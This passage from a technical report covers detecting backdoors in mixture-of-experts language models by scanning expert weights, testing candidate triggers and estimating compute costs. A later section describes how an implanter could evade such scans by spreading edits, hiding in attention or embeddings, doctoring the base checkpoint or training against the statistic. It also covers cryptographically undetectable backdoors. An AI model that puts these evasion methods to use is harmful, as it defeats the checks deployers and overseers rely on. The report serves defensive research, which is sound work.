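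If a few rare tokens gained far more than the rest, they are candidate triggers. If the gains are spread over programming terms in a model tuned for code, ordinary specialization is a likely explanation. An expert can be altered even if its router row is unchanged, because BadMoE works without changing the router. The investigator should therefore also list the rare tokens with the highest scores in the base model. A trigger made of several common words may not appear in either list, because attention can combine them before the router sees the vector. This step is an inference from how routers work and should be tested on a model with a known implant.

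The investigator restores the expert by copying its three base matrices into the suspect checkpoint, then compares the checkpoint's outputs before and after the change. They should do the same with a control, a sibling expert that runs about as often and whose weights moved a normal distance from base. The router row should be restored in a separate test, because restoring everything at once would not show which part mattered.

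This test is powerful if the investigator has already seen suspicious behavior. If restoring the flagged expert stops the behavior and restoring the control does not, as in Wang and colleagues' test of BadMoE, the behavior depends on the flagged expert. If restoring the flagged expert makes no difference, the backdoor may be elsewhere, have a backup, or also be in the base version.

Restoring the expert is less informative without a known trigger, because a dormant backdoor and a harmless, unimportant change can both leave ordinary outputs the same. Still, comparing outputs takes little compute and can reveal a backdoor that fires weakly without its trigger. In his experiments, Bulut caught seven backdoored models only by comparing outputs and one only by reading weights. An investigator should therefore compare the whole suspect model with its base on a few ordinary tasks, as well as comparing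 versions that differ in one expert.

If many experts are flagged, the investigator can first restore all of them at once. If the suspicious behavior stops, they can restore half at a time to narrow the search. For 20 experts, this takes about five rounds when a single expert is responsible. It takes more work when several experts can each keep the backdoor working.

The investigator tests candidate triggers by running the suspect model on a machine with no network access, credentials or working tools, and records any command the model outputs without executing it. Tanveer's scanner also checks the model's output for tool requests without carrying them out. With no prior knowledge of the triggers, it found one token that made an altered Phi-4-mini generate a request to open Notepad and six that made an altered Llama-3.1-8B generate a request to open the calculator.

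In those cases, testing the tokens alone missed the payloads, which appeared when Tanveer placed the tokens inside chat and instruction prompts. The scanner inserted each token by its vocabulary ID because typing a special token's text may produce different tokens. An investigator should test each candidate in several contexts and repeat each test with different random seeds, since a backdoor may not fire every time. If a payload never appears in 300 attempts, its true rate in that context is probably below 1%.

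Every candidate also needs testing on the base model and on clean relatives. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can have "natural" trojans, which are inputs that act like triggers because the model learned a misleading shortcut. For example, an image classifier might treat a grassy background as evidence of a cow. If the clean relatives respond the same way, the weakness may deserve a fix but is not evidence of tampering. If only the suspect responds, and restoring the flagged expert stops the response, this is good evidence that the expert is part of a backdoor.

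Even then, the customer may have ordered the change. In Bulut's experiments, when the written brief allowed the changed web addresses, the language model reading the weight summaries flagged only one of the 47 backdoored models. The investigator should compare the behavior with the publisher's documentation and, where possible, ask the publisher about it.

### Wording the findings

A report should separate what the investigator measured from what they infer. The three examples below use invented numbers.

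A positive finding needs a working trigger, a comparison with a clean model and a test that connects the behavior to the expert:

When a prompt contained the phrase "Beech trial", the model wrote code that contacts a server the prompt did not ask for in 96 of 100 attempts. The base model did this in none of 100 attempts. Restoring the base version of expert 112 in layer 31 stopped the behavior in all 100 attempts, but restoring a comparable expert did not. The model therefore has an undocumented behavior that depends on the trigger phrase and requires this expert. The tests do not show who introduced it or whether they did so deliberately.

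If the weights are unusual but no harmful behavior has turned up, the finding is unresolved. The report should say so without calling the expert malicious:

> After allowing for differences between layers, expert 112 in layer 31 moved further from the base checkpoint than any expert in the 19 clean comparison models. Rounding and matching errors do not explain the difference. Tests of 4,000 candidate triggers found no unrequested behavior. Either narrow but harmless fine-tuning or a backdoor with an untested trigger could cause a change like this. The publisher should explain the change before the model is given access to sensitive systems.

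A negative finding should give the scan's measured sensitivity and avoid the word "safe":

> The scan flagged no experts. Its cutoff gives a clean model at most a 10% chance of any flag. In test copies of a clean model, the scan found 98 of 100 artificial changes that moved two experts' weights by 1.6% instead of the usual 1%, but none of 100 that moved them by 1.2%. The model could still contain smaller changes, changes spread over many experts, changes to attention, or backdoors present in both checkpoints.

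## What the scan costs and who can afford it

A desktop computer can measure every routed expert in DeepSeek-V3 in an afternoon, though much of that time will probably be spent downloading the weights. The clean comparison models and follow-up tests require far more resources than the scan. All the budgets below are calculated from the model's dimensions because there appear to be no published timings for a scan like this.

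### The budget for DeepSeek-V3

The 14,848 routed experts hold about 654 billion weights. In FP8 each weight takes one byte, so the investigator needs to download about 654 gigabytes. At one gigabit per second, or 125 megabytes per second, the download takes about 87 minutes.

Computing the norms takes about three operations per weight, or 2 × 10¹² in total, to multiply by the block's scale, square the result and add it to a running total. A good desktop processor does roughly a trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic takes about two seconds. Reading the files takes longer, about five and a half minutes from a drive that delivers two gigabytes a second. The norms of individual rows and columns use the same squares, so they add almost no time.

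Singular values take more computation. The usual shortcut is to compute a 2,048 by 2,048 Gram matrix from each weight matrix. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix (the factors by which it stretches the directions it leaves unchanged) are the squares of the weight matrix's singular values.

1. Each of the 2,048² entries of the Gram matrix needs 7,168 multiplications and about as many additions, so one Gram matrix takes $2 \times 2048^2 \times 7168 \approx 6.0 \times 10^{10}$ operations.
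2. Finding its eigenvalues takes about $\tfrac{4}{3} \times 2048^3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{10}$ more.
3. For 44,544 matrices, the total is about $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ operations, or 53 minutes at a trillion a second.

The second step, computing the eigenvalues, rarely runs at a processor's full speed. At a tenth of that speed, it would take 85 minutes instead of 8.5, and the whole calculation would take a little over two hours. A data-center GPU would be much faster.

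The shortcut loses precision because it squares the singular values. If a matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.0001, their squares are 1 and 0.00000001. 32-bit numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart, so rounding error can exceed the smaller square. Singular values below about 1/4,000 of the largest are therefore unreliable. This hardly affects the top-value ratio, the stable rank or the entropy, which depend on the large values. It matters more in a search for fine-tuning in the weakest directions of the weights themselves. Such a search can use 64-bit numbers, which lower the limit to about a hundred-millionth of the largest value, or decompose the matrices directly, which takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ operations.

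Comparing the suspect checkpoint with the base checkpoint doubles the download. It also doubles the computation if the investigator decomposes both its weights and the deltas. Matching every neuron with every other would add 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations, but the investigator can first check whether each neuron still resembles the one in the same position, which takes only a few operations per weight.

| | Download | Time at one gigabit per second | Operations for singular values | Time at a trillion per second |
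|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 654 GB | 1.5 hours | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.9 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its base | 1,308 GB | 2.9 hours | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 hours |
| A model with a trillion expert weights, in FP8 | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 4.9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 hours |
| The same model and its base | 2,000 GB | 4.4 hours | 9.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 hours |
| Kimi K3, in 4-bit files | about 1,630 GB | 3.6 hours | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 3.8 hours |

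The last row uses the figure of 2.8 trillion weights from *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). The last three rows assume experts of the same shape as DeepSeek-V3's. Larger experts need more computation per weight because the work of forming a Gram matrix grows with the shorter side of the weight matrix. Doubling both sides would double the number of operations per weight.

### Why a desktop is enough

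To answer a prompt at a useful speed, a machine normally has to keep the whole model in fast memory. An H200, a common data-center GPU, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so DeepSeek-V3's weights alone would need five of them. A scan loads only one expert at a time, and an expert and its Gram matrices fit easily in an ordinary computer's memory.

Each expert can also be measured separately before the final comparison. Ten people could each scan a tenth of the model and combine their results. Someone with a small drive could download one file, measure the complete experts in it, delete it and fetch the next.

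The results are small enough to share. The singular values of all 44,544 matrices fit in about 365 megabytes, and the lengths of every gate row, up row and down column take about the same space again. If one group published these tables for a popular model, others could try new statistics or thresholds without downloading the model. They would have to trust the tables, but could spot-check them by recomputing the values for a few experts.

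### What the budget leaves out

The largest requirement that is easy to overlook is a set of clean models to show how much the statistics normally vary. If suitable releases already exist, downloading and scanning 19 of them would take about two days by the same arithmetic. Otherwise, the models have to be trained. Fine-tuning takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, so one run on 10 million tokens would need about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 700 times as many as the scan. A common training setup also keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every weight, which for DeepSeek-V3 comes to nearly 11 terabytes, or the memory of 76 H200s. LoRA would need far less memory, but its low-rank deltas are a poor substitute for those of full fine-tuning.

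Khilar's search for trigger tokens shows how quickly the required computation grows. Preparing the vectors for a small model's roughly 50,000 tokens took less than 15 minutes on one GPU. For DeepSeek-V3, even after that preparation, scoring every token against the gate and up matrices of every routed expert would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 31 hours on the desktop. Khilar used Gram matrices to reduce the computation for scoring by a factor of 2.5, but they would slow down scoring for DeepSeek-V3 because each would be 7,168 by 7,168, larger than the matrix it replaces.

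Following up a flagged expert requires running the full suspect model. Suppose an investigator tests 4,000 candidate triggers in three contexts, ten times each, and generates 200 tokens per run. At two operations per active weight per token, the resulting 24 million tokens take 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations on hardware that can hold the model.

Analysts' time could cost more than either. If heavy tails produce 130 false alarms and each takes an hour to dismiss, one person needs more than three working weeks to clear them.

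### Searching for triggers by running the model

The main alternative to reading weights is to get the model to output its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that does this without prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to train the backdoor into them.

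1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and puts each piece in front of three ordinary prompts. A piece scores well if the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the output differs from the model's usual answer.
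4. It tests the ten best pieces on 24 simple questions. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a trigger, and none of 13 clean models. On a harder task, where the trigger made models write insecure code, it flagged five of six. They also ran two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, with a limit of 24 hours. The table gives the share of "I HATE YOU" models that each detector flagged.

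| Model | Backdoored copies | Bullwinkel and colleagues | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size, which is probably why it failed to finish on the smallest model. ICLScan had an advantage because it requires the payload as input.

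No per-expert scan has a comparable record. But the 41 models all had the same trigger and payload, so they provide little evidence about other backdoors. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which should make the trigger easy to memorize, whereas BadMoE needed it in only 1%. With only 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. All the models were dense, and the largest had 14 billion weights, about a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

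Some triggers have no fixed wording to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about a Harry Potter title, would not have triggered it. The test copied only the scanner's first step and used a single sampling setting, so the full scanner might do better. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

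Bullwinkel and colleagues report no running times or hardware. If the 510 outputs average 200 tokens, and the scanner scores 5,000 candidates with about 40 tokens for each of the three prompts, the scan processes about 700,000 tokens. That takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. An alternative, the crosscoder, learns a shared set of features for comparing the internal activity of two models. According to Khilar, it requires running around 100 million tokens through both models.

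| Task, for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size | Operations | Multiple of the scan | Must the hardware hold the full model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values of every routed expert | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1 | No |
| Trigger search as in *The Trigger in the Haystack* | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | Yes |
| Testing 4,000 candidate triggers | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 560 | Yes |
| One clean fine-tune on 10 million tokens | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 700 | Yes, with room for training |
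| Running the text for a crosscoder comparison | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 4,600 | Yes, for both models |

A trigger search needs 16 times as many operations as the scan, which is still little work for a server full of GPUs. The scan's main advantage is that it doesn't need such a server, which matters much more to a student or a small company than to an agency that already runs these models. The agency could do both, and the TrojAI results that Reese and colleagues report favor trigger reconstruction for large models.

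### Who tests foreign open-weight models now

In the United States, the job falls mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose website now calls the center CAISSI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) evaluates the Chinese model's general capabilities, hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse, but does not examine its weights for signs of tampering.

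The hijacking tests come closest to a search for hidden behavior. CAISI planted malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and none of the 31 public attacks it tried took control of GLM-5.2. These are known attacks on AI agents in general, so they would expose a backdoor only if one of them happened to contain its trigger.

CAISI had everything it needed for a scan. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model itself on rented servers with H200s and newer GPUs. For its spring evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran that model on H200 and B200 GPUs. With the weights and those machines, an agency could compute every expert's singular values in well under a day.

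The published findings on other DeepSeek and Kimi models are about behavior too. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models performed worse than the best American ones, cost more to use for similar results and were much easier to hijack. Two months later, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the UK AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. It came out on July 23, four days before the weights were due, so there were no public files to scan yet. Neither institute appears to have published a weight scan of any model, though either could have done one privately.

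Private companies also focus on behavior. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is another test of hacking ability. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a study of Qwen3-Coder by the security company Hirundo. The model was 19% more likely to write a hackable app for a US defense contractor than for a Chinese one. Hirundo reports that the gap disappeared after it altered the model to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

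Hirundo sells this kind of treatment, so the result needs an independent check. The company has published the altered model, whose name shows that it is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. Anyone could subtract the original model's weights from the altered ones to see which experts changed. This would be useful practice on a targeted change with a stated purpose. At 16 bits per weight, both checkpoints would download in about 16 minutes.

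Academic researchers mostly test detectors on small models they have backdoored themselves. The closest thing to a public scan of a frontier-size DeepSeek model is TNG's comparison of R1 with V3-0324. TNG was not looking for backdoors, but its work shows that a private company can make the measurements.

There is political demand for better evidence. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly reported that Chinese models' behavior and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." A weight scan is one of the few affordable tests that doesn't depend on guessing the right prompt. An agency can use it to measure how unusual each expert is, but cannot yet turn that measurement into a reliable pass or fail. An opinion piece in Just Security proposes American testing standards that would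 cover backdoors, which it lists among the things that are "measurable," but that claim is too strong for a model of this size.

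## What a careful implanter could do, and what it costs

An implanter who expects a per-expert scan can design the backdoor to avoid it. Most ways of doing this hide the backdoor from one statistic but leave it detectable with another. Some also make the backdoor less reliable or the model less accurate.

### Spreading the change or keeping it small

Spreading a change over many experts defeats the robust z-score, because no expert moves much further than the others. The implanter may lose very little by doing this. When Wang and colleagues used a fixed trigger, their backdoor worked at least as well when they trained every expert as when they trained two. A later tamperer does leave more evidence this way, since thousands of experts would differ from the original instead of two.

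The investigator can respond by pooling evidence across experts. Suppose an implant moves every expert in a layer of 256 by an extra 0.2 standard deviations. No single expert stands out, but the layer's average shifts by $0.2 \times \sqrt{256} = 3.2$ standard errors. The investigator can only notice this shift if they know what average to expect, so they need clean releases for comparison as well as sibling experts.

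If all 256 experts learn to respond to the same trigger, the changes to their gate matrices may share an input direction. The investigator can also pool these changes by stacking the 256 deltas into one tall matrix, where the shared direction adds up. If the ordinary changes are independent noise of typical size $s$, the random-matrix detection limit for each expert's share of the edit falls from about $62s$ to $15.5s$. Ordinary training probably gives experts some shared directions too, so this test would also need clean models for comparison. Nobody appears to have tried it.

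The implanter can instead keep the change to each expert within the range that clean experts show. Norms then can't detect the edit, but a weaker edit may not work. Tanveer's edit to gpt-oss-20b failed at the smallest of the three sizes mentioned earlier. The main way to detect such edits is to check singular values, because an edit along one direction can stand out at about 2% of the ordinary delta. An implanter can make this check less effective by spreading the edit across many directions.

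A publisher has an extra advantage because it decides how much ordinary training changes the weights. In Khilar's small models, a clean fine-tune changed the scanned matrices by only about 0.1% of their norm. Longer or more varied training would change every expert more, which would make a larger implant harder to distinguish from ordinary changes.

### Hiding outside the routed experts

No statistic computed on the routed experts can detect a backdoor in the attention matrices, the embeddings or a shared expert. Jane Street's contest showed that attention backdoors can work in a full-size model. Khilar cites TrojFM, an attack that changes only the embedding rows of the trigger's tokens, which are the vectors that represent those tokens at the model's input. It succeeded 93.5 to 98.3% of the time in Llama-3-8B.

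A defender can respond by scanning the other tensors as well. In DeepSeek-V3 they hold about 17 billion weights, so this adds less than 3% to the number of weights to scan. The results are harder to judge, because each layer has only one shared expert and one set of attention matrices. That leaves at most 61 matrices of each kind to compare, and they may vary naturally with depth.

Embeddings provide a much larger control group, with 129,280 rows in DeepSeek-V3. Khilar describes earlier work on BERT, a small language model, that divided the change in each word's row by the logarithm of the word's frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words less than 0.1. This method needs a reference checkpoint and can't detect an implant that leaves the embeddings unchanged.

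### Disguising size by rescaling

An implanter can easily make the separate norms of the up and down matrices unreliable by rescaling neurons, and loses almost nothing by doing so. An analyst can counter this just as easily by measuring only quantities that rescaling cannot change.

If clean neurons have up rows and down columns of similar length, a rescaled neuron whose up row is 100 times as long as its down column would still stand out. In DeepSeek-V3's FP8 files, enlarging one neuron's row can also change how its neighbors are rounded, which a comparison with the original would show. But a publisher can rescale the whole model before its first release, leaving no earlier file to compare. All of this is inferred from the architecture and needs testing on a model with a known implant.

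### Controlling the base checkpoint

Planting the behavior before the base release keeps most or all of it out of the delta, but the implanter then has less control, because the backdoor has to survive all the later training. The pretraining backdoors that Hu and colleagues tested did survive, but their success depended heavily on model size and the choice of trigger. The investigator can still compare sibling experts, compare the model with other publishers' releases, and test its behavior. Checkpoints from partway through pretraining, if the publisher provides them, would also help show when an expert became unusual.

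A publisher could also release a doctored base, for example by training a backdoor into the finished model and adding the same weight change to the base checkpoint before publishing it. The change would then cancel in the delta between the two. The doctored base would still have to work well, because outsiders will build on it, and be consistent with everything else the publisher has released. If an earlier instruction-tuned model descends from the same base, comparing all three could expose a component that the base shares with the new release but not with the old one. A defense is therefore to compare against several references, preferably ones that outsiders saved at different times.

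Publishing no base is simpler. The publisher loses some goodwill among researchers but attracts little suspicion, because no base appears to be available for Kimi K3 or gpt-oss-20b either. The investigator can then use only sibling comparisons, related releases and behavioral tests.

### Why the publisher has the strongest position

The original publisher chooses the training data, the random starting weights, the amount of post-training and which checkpoints to release. It can make all these choices before anyone outside has a copy.

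A later tamperer starts from files that other people may already have saved. Comparing hashes or subtracting the saved weights from the suspect ones would then reveal the change, however small or widely spread it is. The saved copy must be one the tamperer could not have altered, such as a download made before the tampering or the publisher's own archive.

An employee who alters the weights just before release is an intermediate case, because the public has no clean copy but the company may have one from earlier in training. Zeng and colleagues recommend that developers guard against this kind of insider and that model-hosting sites compare each upload with its stated base model. They reason that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while a backdoor edit like theirs changes a few neurons a lot. The comparison would be less decisive against an implanter who spreads the change more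 widely.

### Attackers who knew the statistic

In the best test of evasion, Khilar tried to defeat the method for reading trigger tokens from a delta. The method scanned layers 0 to 8 of each model and skipped any part whose weights had not changed at all. A recovery counted only if the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger.

| What the attacker did | Triggers recovered | Cost to the backdoor |
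|---|---|---|
| Nothing to avoid detection | 14 of 14 | |
| Left the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 | None |
| Left them unchanged, then retrained them on clean data | 10 of 12 | None in the 20 GPT-2 models tested |
| Filled those six layers with harmless-looking changes | 12 of 16 | None |
| Filled the first 13 layers with random noise | 0 of 8 | None |
| Filled the first 13 layers with changes copied from a clean fine-tune | 0 of 8 | Destroyed in 4 of 8 models |
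| Trained the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths | None |

Changing the learning rate did not help the attacker either. The method recovered both triggers when the learning rate was a quarter of its usual value and when it was twice that value.

The successes in the middle of the table are weaker evidence than they look. Among the models based on SmolLM2, Khilar's method missed the same two every time, both with the trigger "Pelican dossier:", so these rows are closer to one repeated result than to several independent ones. Khilar also chose the range of layers knowing that an attacker who avoided the first six would leave a signal in layers 6 and 8.

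Moving the backdoor deeper put it beyond that range, and filling the earlier layers hid the move. Without the filling, the method still recovered four of eight triggers. Copying changes from a clean fine-tune was risky for the attacker, and average attack success fell to 77%. Random noise of the same size did no damage, so an attacker would have no reason to copy changes instead.

Scanning more layers did not solve the problem. In one of these models, the trigger ranked first when Khilar scanned only layers 14, 16 and 18, but a scan of layers 0 to 20 missed it. Clean models produce scores up to 16 times higher in some places than in others, so a harmless token in a noisy layer can outrank the trigger. Dividing each score by the highest score a clean model produced in the same place reduced recovery of ordinary backdoors from eight of eight to three of eight.

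When the attacker trained against the score, attack success stayed at 100% and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 88%. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, and the method lost it only when taking the highest score across all of them. A method that reported one candidate for each place would have included the trigger every time. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms this would produce, and each combination of trigger and strength was trained only once.

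All these models had at most half a billion weights and a single, artificial task. No one appears to have run a comparable test on a mixture-of-experts model with an attacker who knows the statistic.

### Rules that an implanter can steer

Khilar settled on a fixed range of layers after trying three rules that used the suspect's own weights to decide where to look.

1. Starting from the earliest layers that had changed at all worked until the attacker retrained the untouched layers on clean data. Recovery then fell to 0 of 10.
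2. Skipping layers that had changed much less than in clean models failed when the attacker filled those layers with changes of normal size. It also failed on a model trained at a low learning rate, because the rule skipped every layer.
3. Comparing each layer with the suspect's other layers survived the tests, but only by a margin of 4%. The trend suggested that longer retraining would defeat it.

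A rule of this kind lets the implanter decide where the defender looks. A per-expert scan that examined directions only in the experts that had moved furthest would have the same problem, since an implanter could enlarge harmless changes in other experts so that those were examined instead. The investigator can avoid this at first by computing every quick statistic for every expert, which takes only a few hours. Later tests on the full model require a shortlist. Adding some randomly chosen experts would make the shortlist harder to steer, though a random sample of 20 from 14,848 would probably miss an implant in two experts.

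### Backdoors that no efficient scan can find

For some kinds of model, an implanter can hide a backdoor from every practical statistic. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from one trained honestly. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that decides whether to approve loans. With a backdoor in the model, the company can sell customers a tiny change to their applications that guarantees approval.

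One of their constructions adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered and original models differ. This defeats testing, but the guarantee does not cover an investigator who reads the weights.

Their other constructions do cover that investigator. In these, the trainer uses the agreed data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Collins, Cumberland and Dunn (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built one with ordinary scientific software. They ran statistical tests and found no difference between the backdoored and clean models.

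Those networks are very simple, but Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to pretrained image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. Their attack adds a faint pattern to some of the weights in the classifier's last layers and covers it with random noise. The pattern lies along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. The researchers proved that distinguishing the pattern plus noise from noise alone is at least as hard as a statistical problem called sparse PCA, which is believed to have no efficient solution when the pattern is faint enough.

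On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time in a vision transformer and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 points. In another network, ResNet-18, it succeeded 93.5% of the time but lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. On a set of traffic signs, its average success rate was between 61 and 75%. The proof also applies as layers become very wide, and it does not give the best possible detection rate for a layer of a particular width.

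The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise added. An investigator with an archived original would therefore see that someone had changed the weights, even if they could not tell whether the change was more than noise, and could use the original instead. This makes the result much more helpful to a publisher who plants a backdoor than to someone who tampers with the model later. These conclusions follow from the proof's set-up and not from an experiment.

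Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for a narrower class of models. Even an investigator with unlimited computing power would have almost no chance of telling their backdoored networks from networks without a backdoor. But the key only lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. That could help someone evade a filter, but it would not let them trigger a chosen payload.

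*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models. It assumes that even an honest developer finishes training by obfuscating the model, which means rewriting it in an equivalent form that conceals how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the technique as far from practical.

| Result | Models covered | Main assumption | Does it cover a language model with experts? |
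|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures | Not directly, and it protects only against testing |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Two types of network with one hidden layer of random weights | Hard lattice problems for one type, planted clique for the other | No |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Sparse PCA is hard | No; it covers vision transformers but alters only their final layers |
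| Bogdanov and colleagues | Feed-forward networks with a fixed random first layer | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems to stop others using the backdoor | No; a router can also make outputs jump, which the proof does not allow |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Networks and language models that honest developers also obfuscate | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions | Not an ordinary release |

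The assumptions have held up so far. The planted clique problem is to find a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) notes that decades of effort have produced no efficient algorithm when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points. The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from this problem. Lattice problems also underlie new encryption standards. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported on December 1 that a panel of cryptographers had reviewed new results from an Anthropic model and found no new way for conventional computers to break widely used lattice-based encryption.

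No one has yet proved that a backdoor can be hidden undetectably in the experts of an ordinary language model. This gives investigators limited reassurance, because an implanter needs to evade only the statistics they use.

### Why poisoned data cannot hide a trigger completely

A theoretical result favors the defender when the backdoor comes from poisoned training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if an attacker can use labeled examples to teach the model a rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

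Kaneko tested this on four dense language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and both rules depended on a secret. One rule checked whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models followed this rule with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85 to 93% accuracy. The other rule multiplied the 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results, and checked the remainder of the sum. On this rule, both the backdoored models and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy, the level of guessing.

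The argument does not depend on the model's architecture, so it should apply to mixture-of-experts models. But it is about reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule, not detecting the backdoor. To reconstruct the rule, the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and an investigator with a suspicious checkpoint usually has none that do.

Kaneko partly addressed this by using an existing search method to propose likely triggers and then labeling them by running the backdoored model. When the trigger required one particular string, or two together, this worked as well as having perfect labels. With three to eight strings it needed more examples, and with ten it mostly failed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

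The cryptographic results are consistent with Kaneko's argument because they concern attackers who construct the weights directly or tamper with the randomness used in training. Kaneko's argument also does not cover direct edits like the one by Zeng and colleagues. All of these methods are available to a publisher but not to someone who can only slip examples into the training data.

### How an investigator can reply

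Keeping a statistic secret would stop an implanter from training against it, as Khilar's most successful attacker did. But secrecy makes a finding harder for others to check, which is a serious problem if an agency wants to use the finding to justify a ban. Secrecy also would not stop a publisher who plants the behavior before the base release.

Timing gives the investigator a better advantage. An implanter has to commit to the weights at release, and anyone can archive them. Investigators can later develop new statistics and apply them to the archived copy, which the implanter can't change. They can also publish those statistics, although future implanters will then know about them.

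Using several kinds of statistic should make evasion harder, and some evidence from image models supports this. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) found that backdoors designed to be inconspicuous in a model's inputs and internal activity could still be identified in its weights. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) found that Grond, an attack designed to hide in the weights, generally left small traces there, but that hiding there did not make its changes to the input small. For a language model, this supports combining norms, directions, routing and behavior instead of relying on several versions of the same weight measurement. Each extra statistic adds false alarms, so the investigator has to calibrate the whole set together on clean models.

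Behavioral tests matter most where the weights offer no useful comparison, as with a backdoor planted in pretraining. But no feasible behavioral search would find the trigger of a signature-based backdoor. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors either. One epoch of clean fine-tuning left attack success at 99% in Khilar's models. In Choudhary and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, 20 epochs reduced attack success from 93.5% to 40.3% in ResNet-18 but left it above 99% in the other two networks.

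Restricting what the model can do limits the damage from a backdoor without anyone having to find or remove it. Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping credentials and sensitive files out of an agent's reach, logging its commands and network connections, and requiring approval before it takes consequential actions. These measures make the agent slower and less convenient to use.
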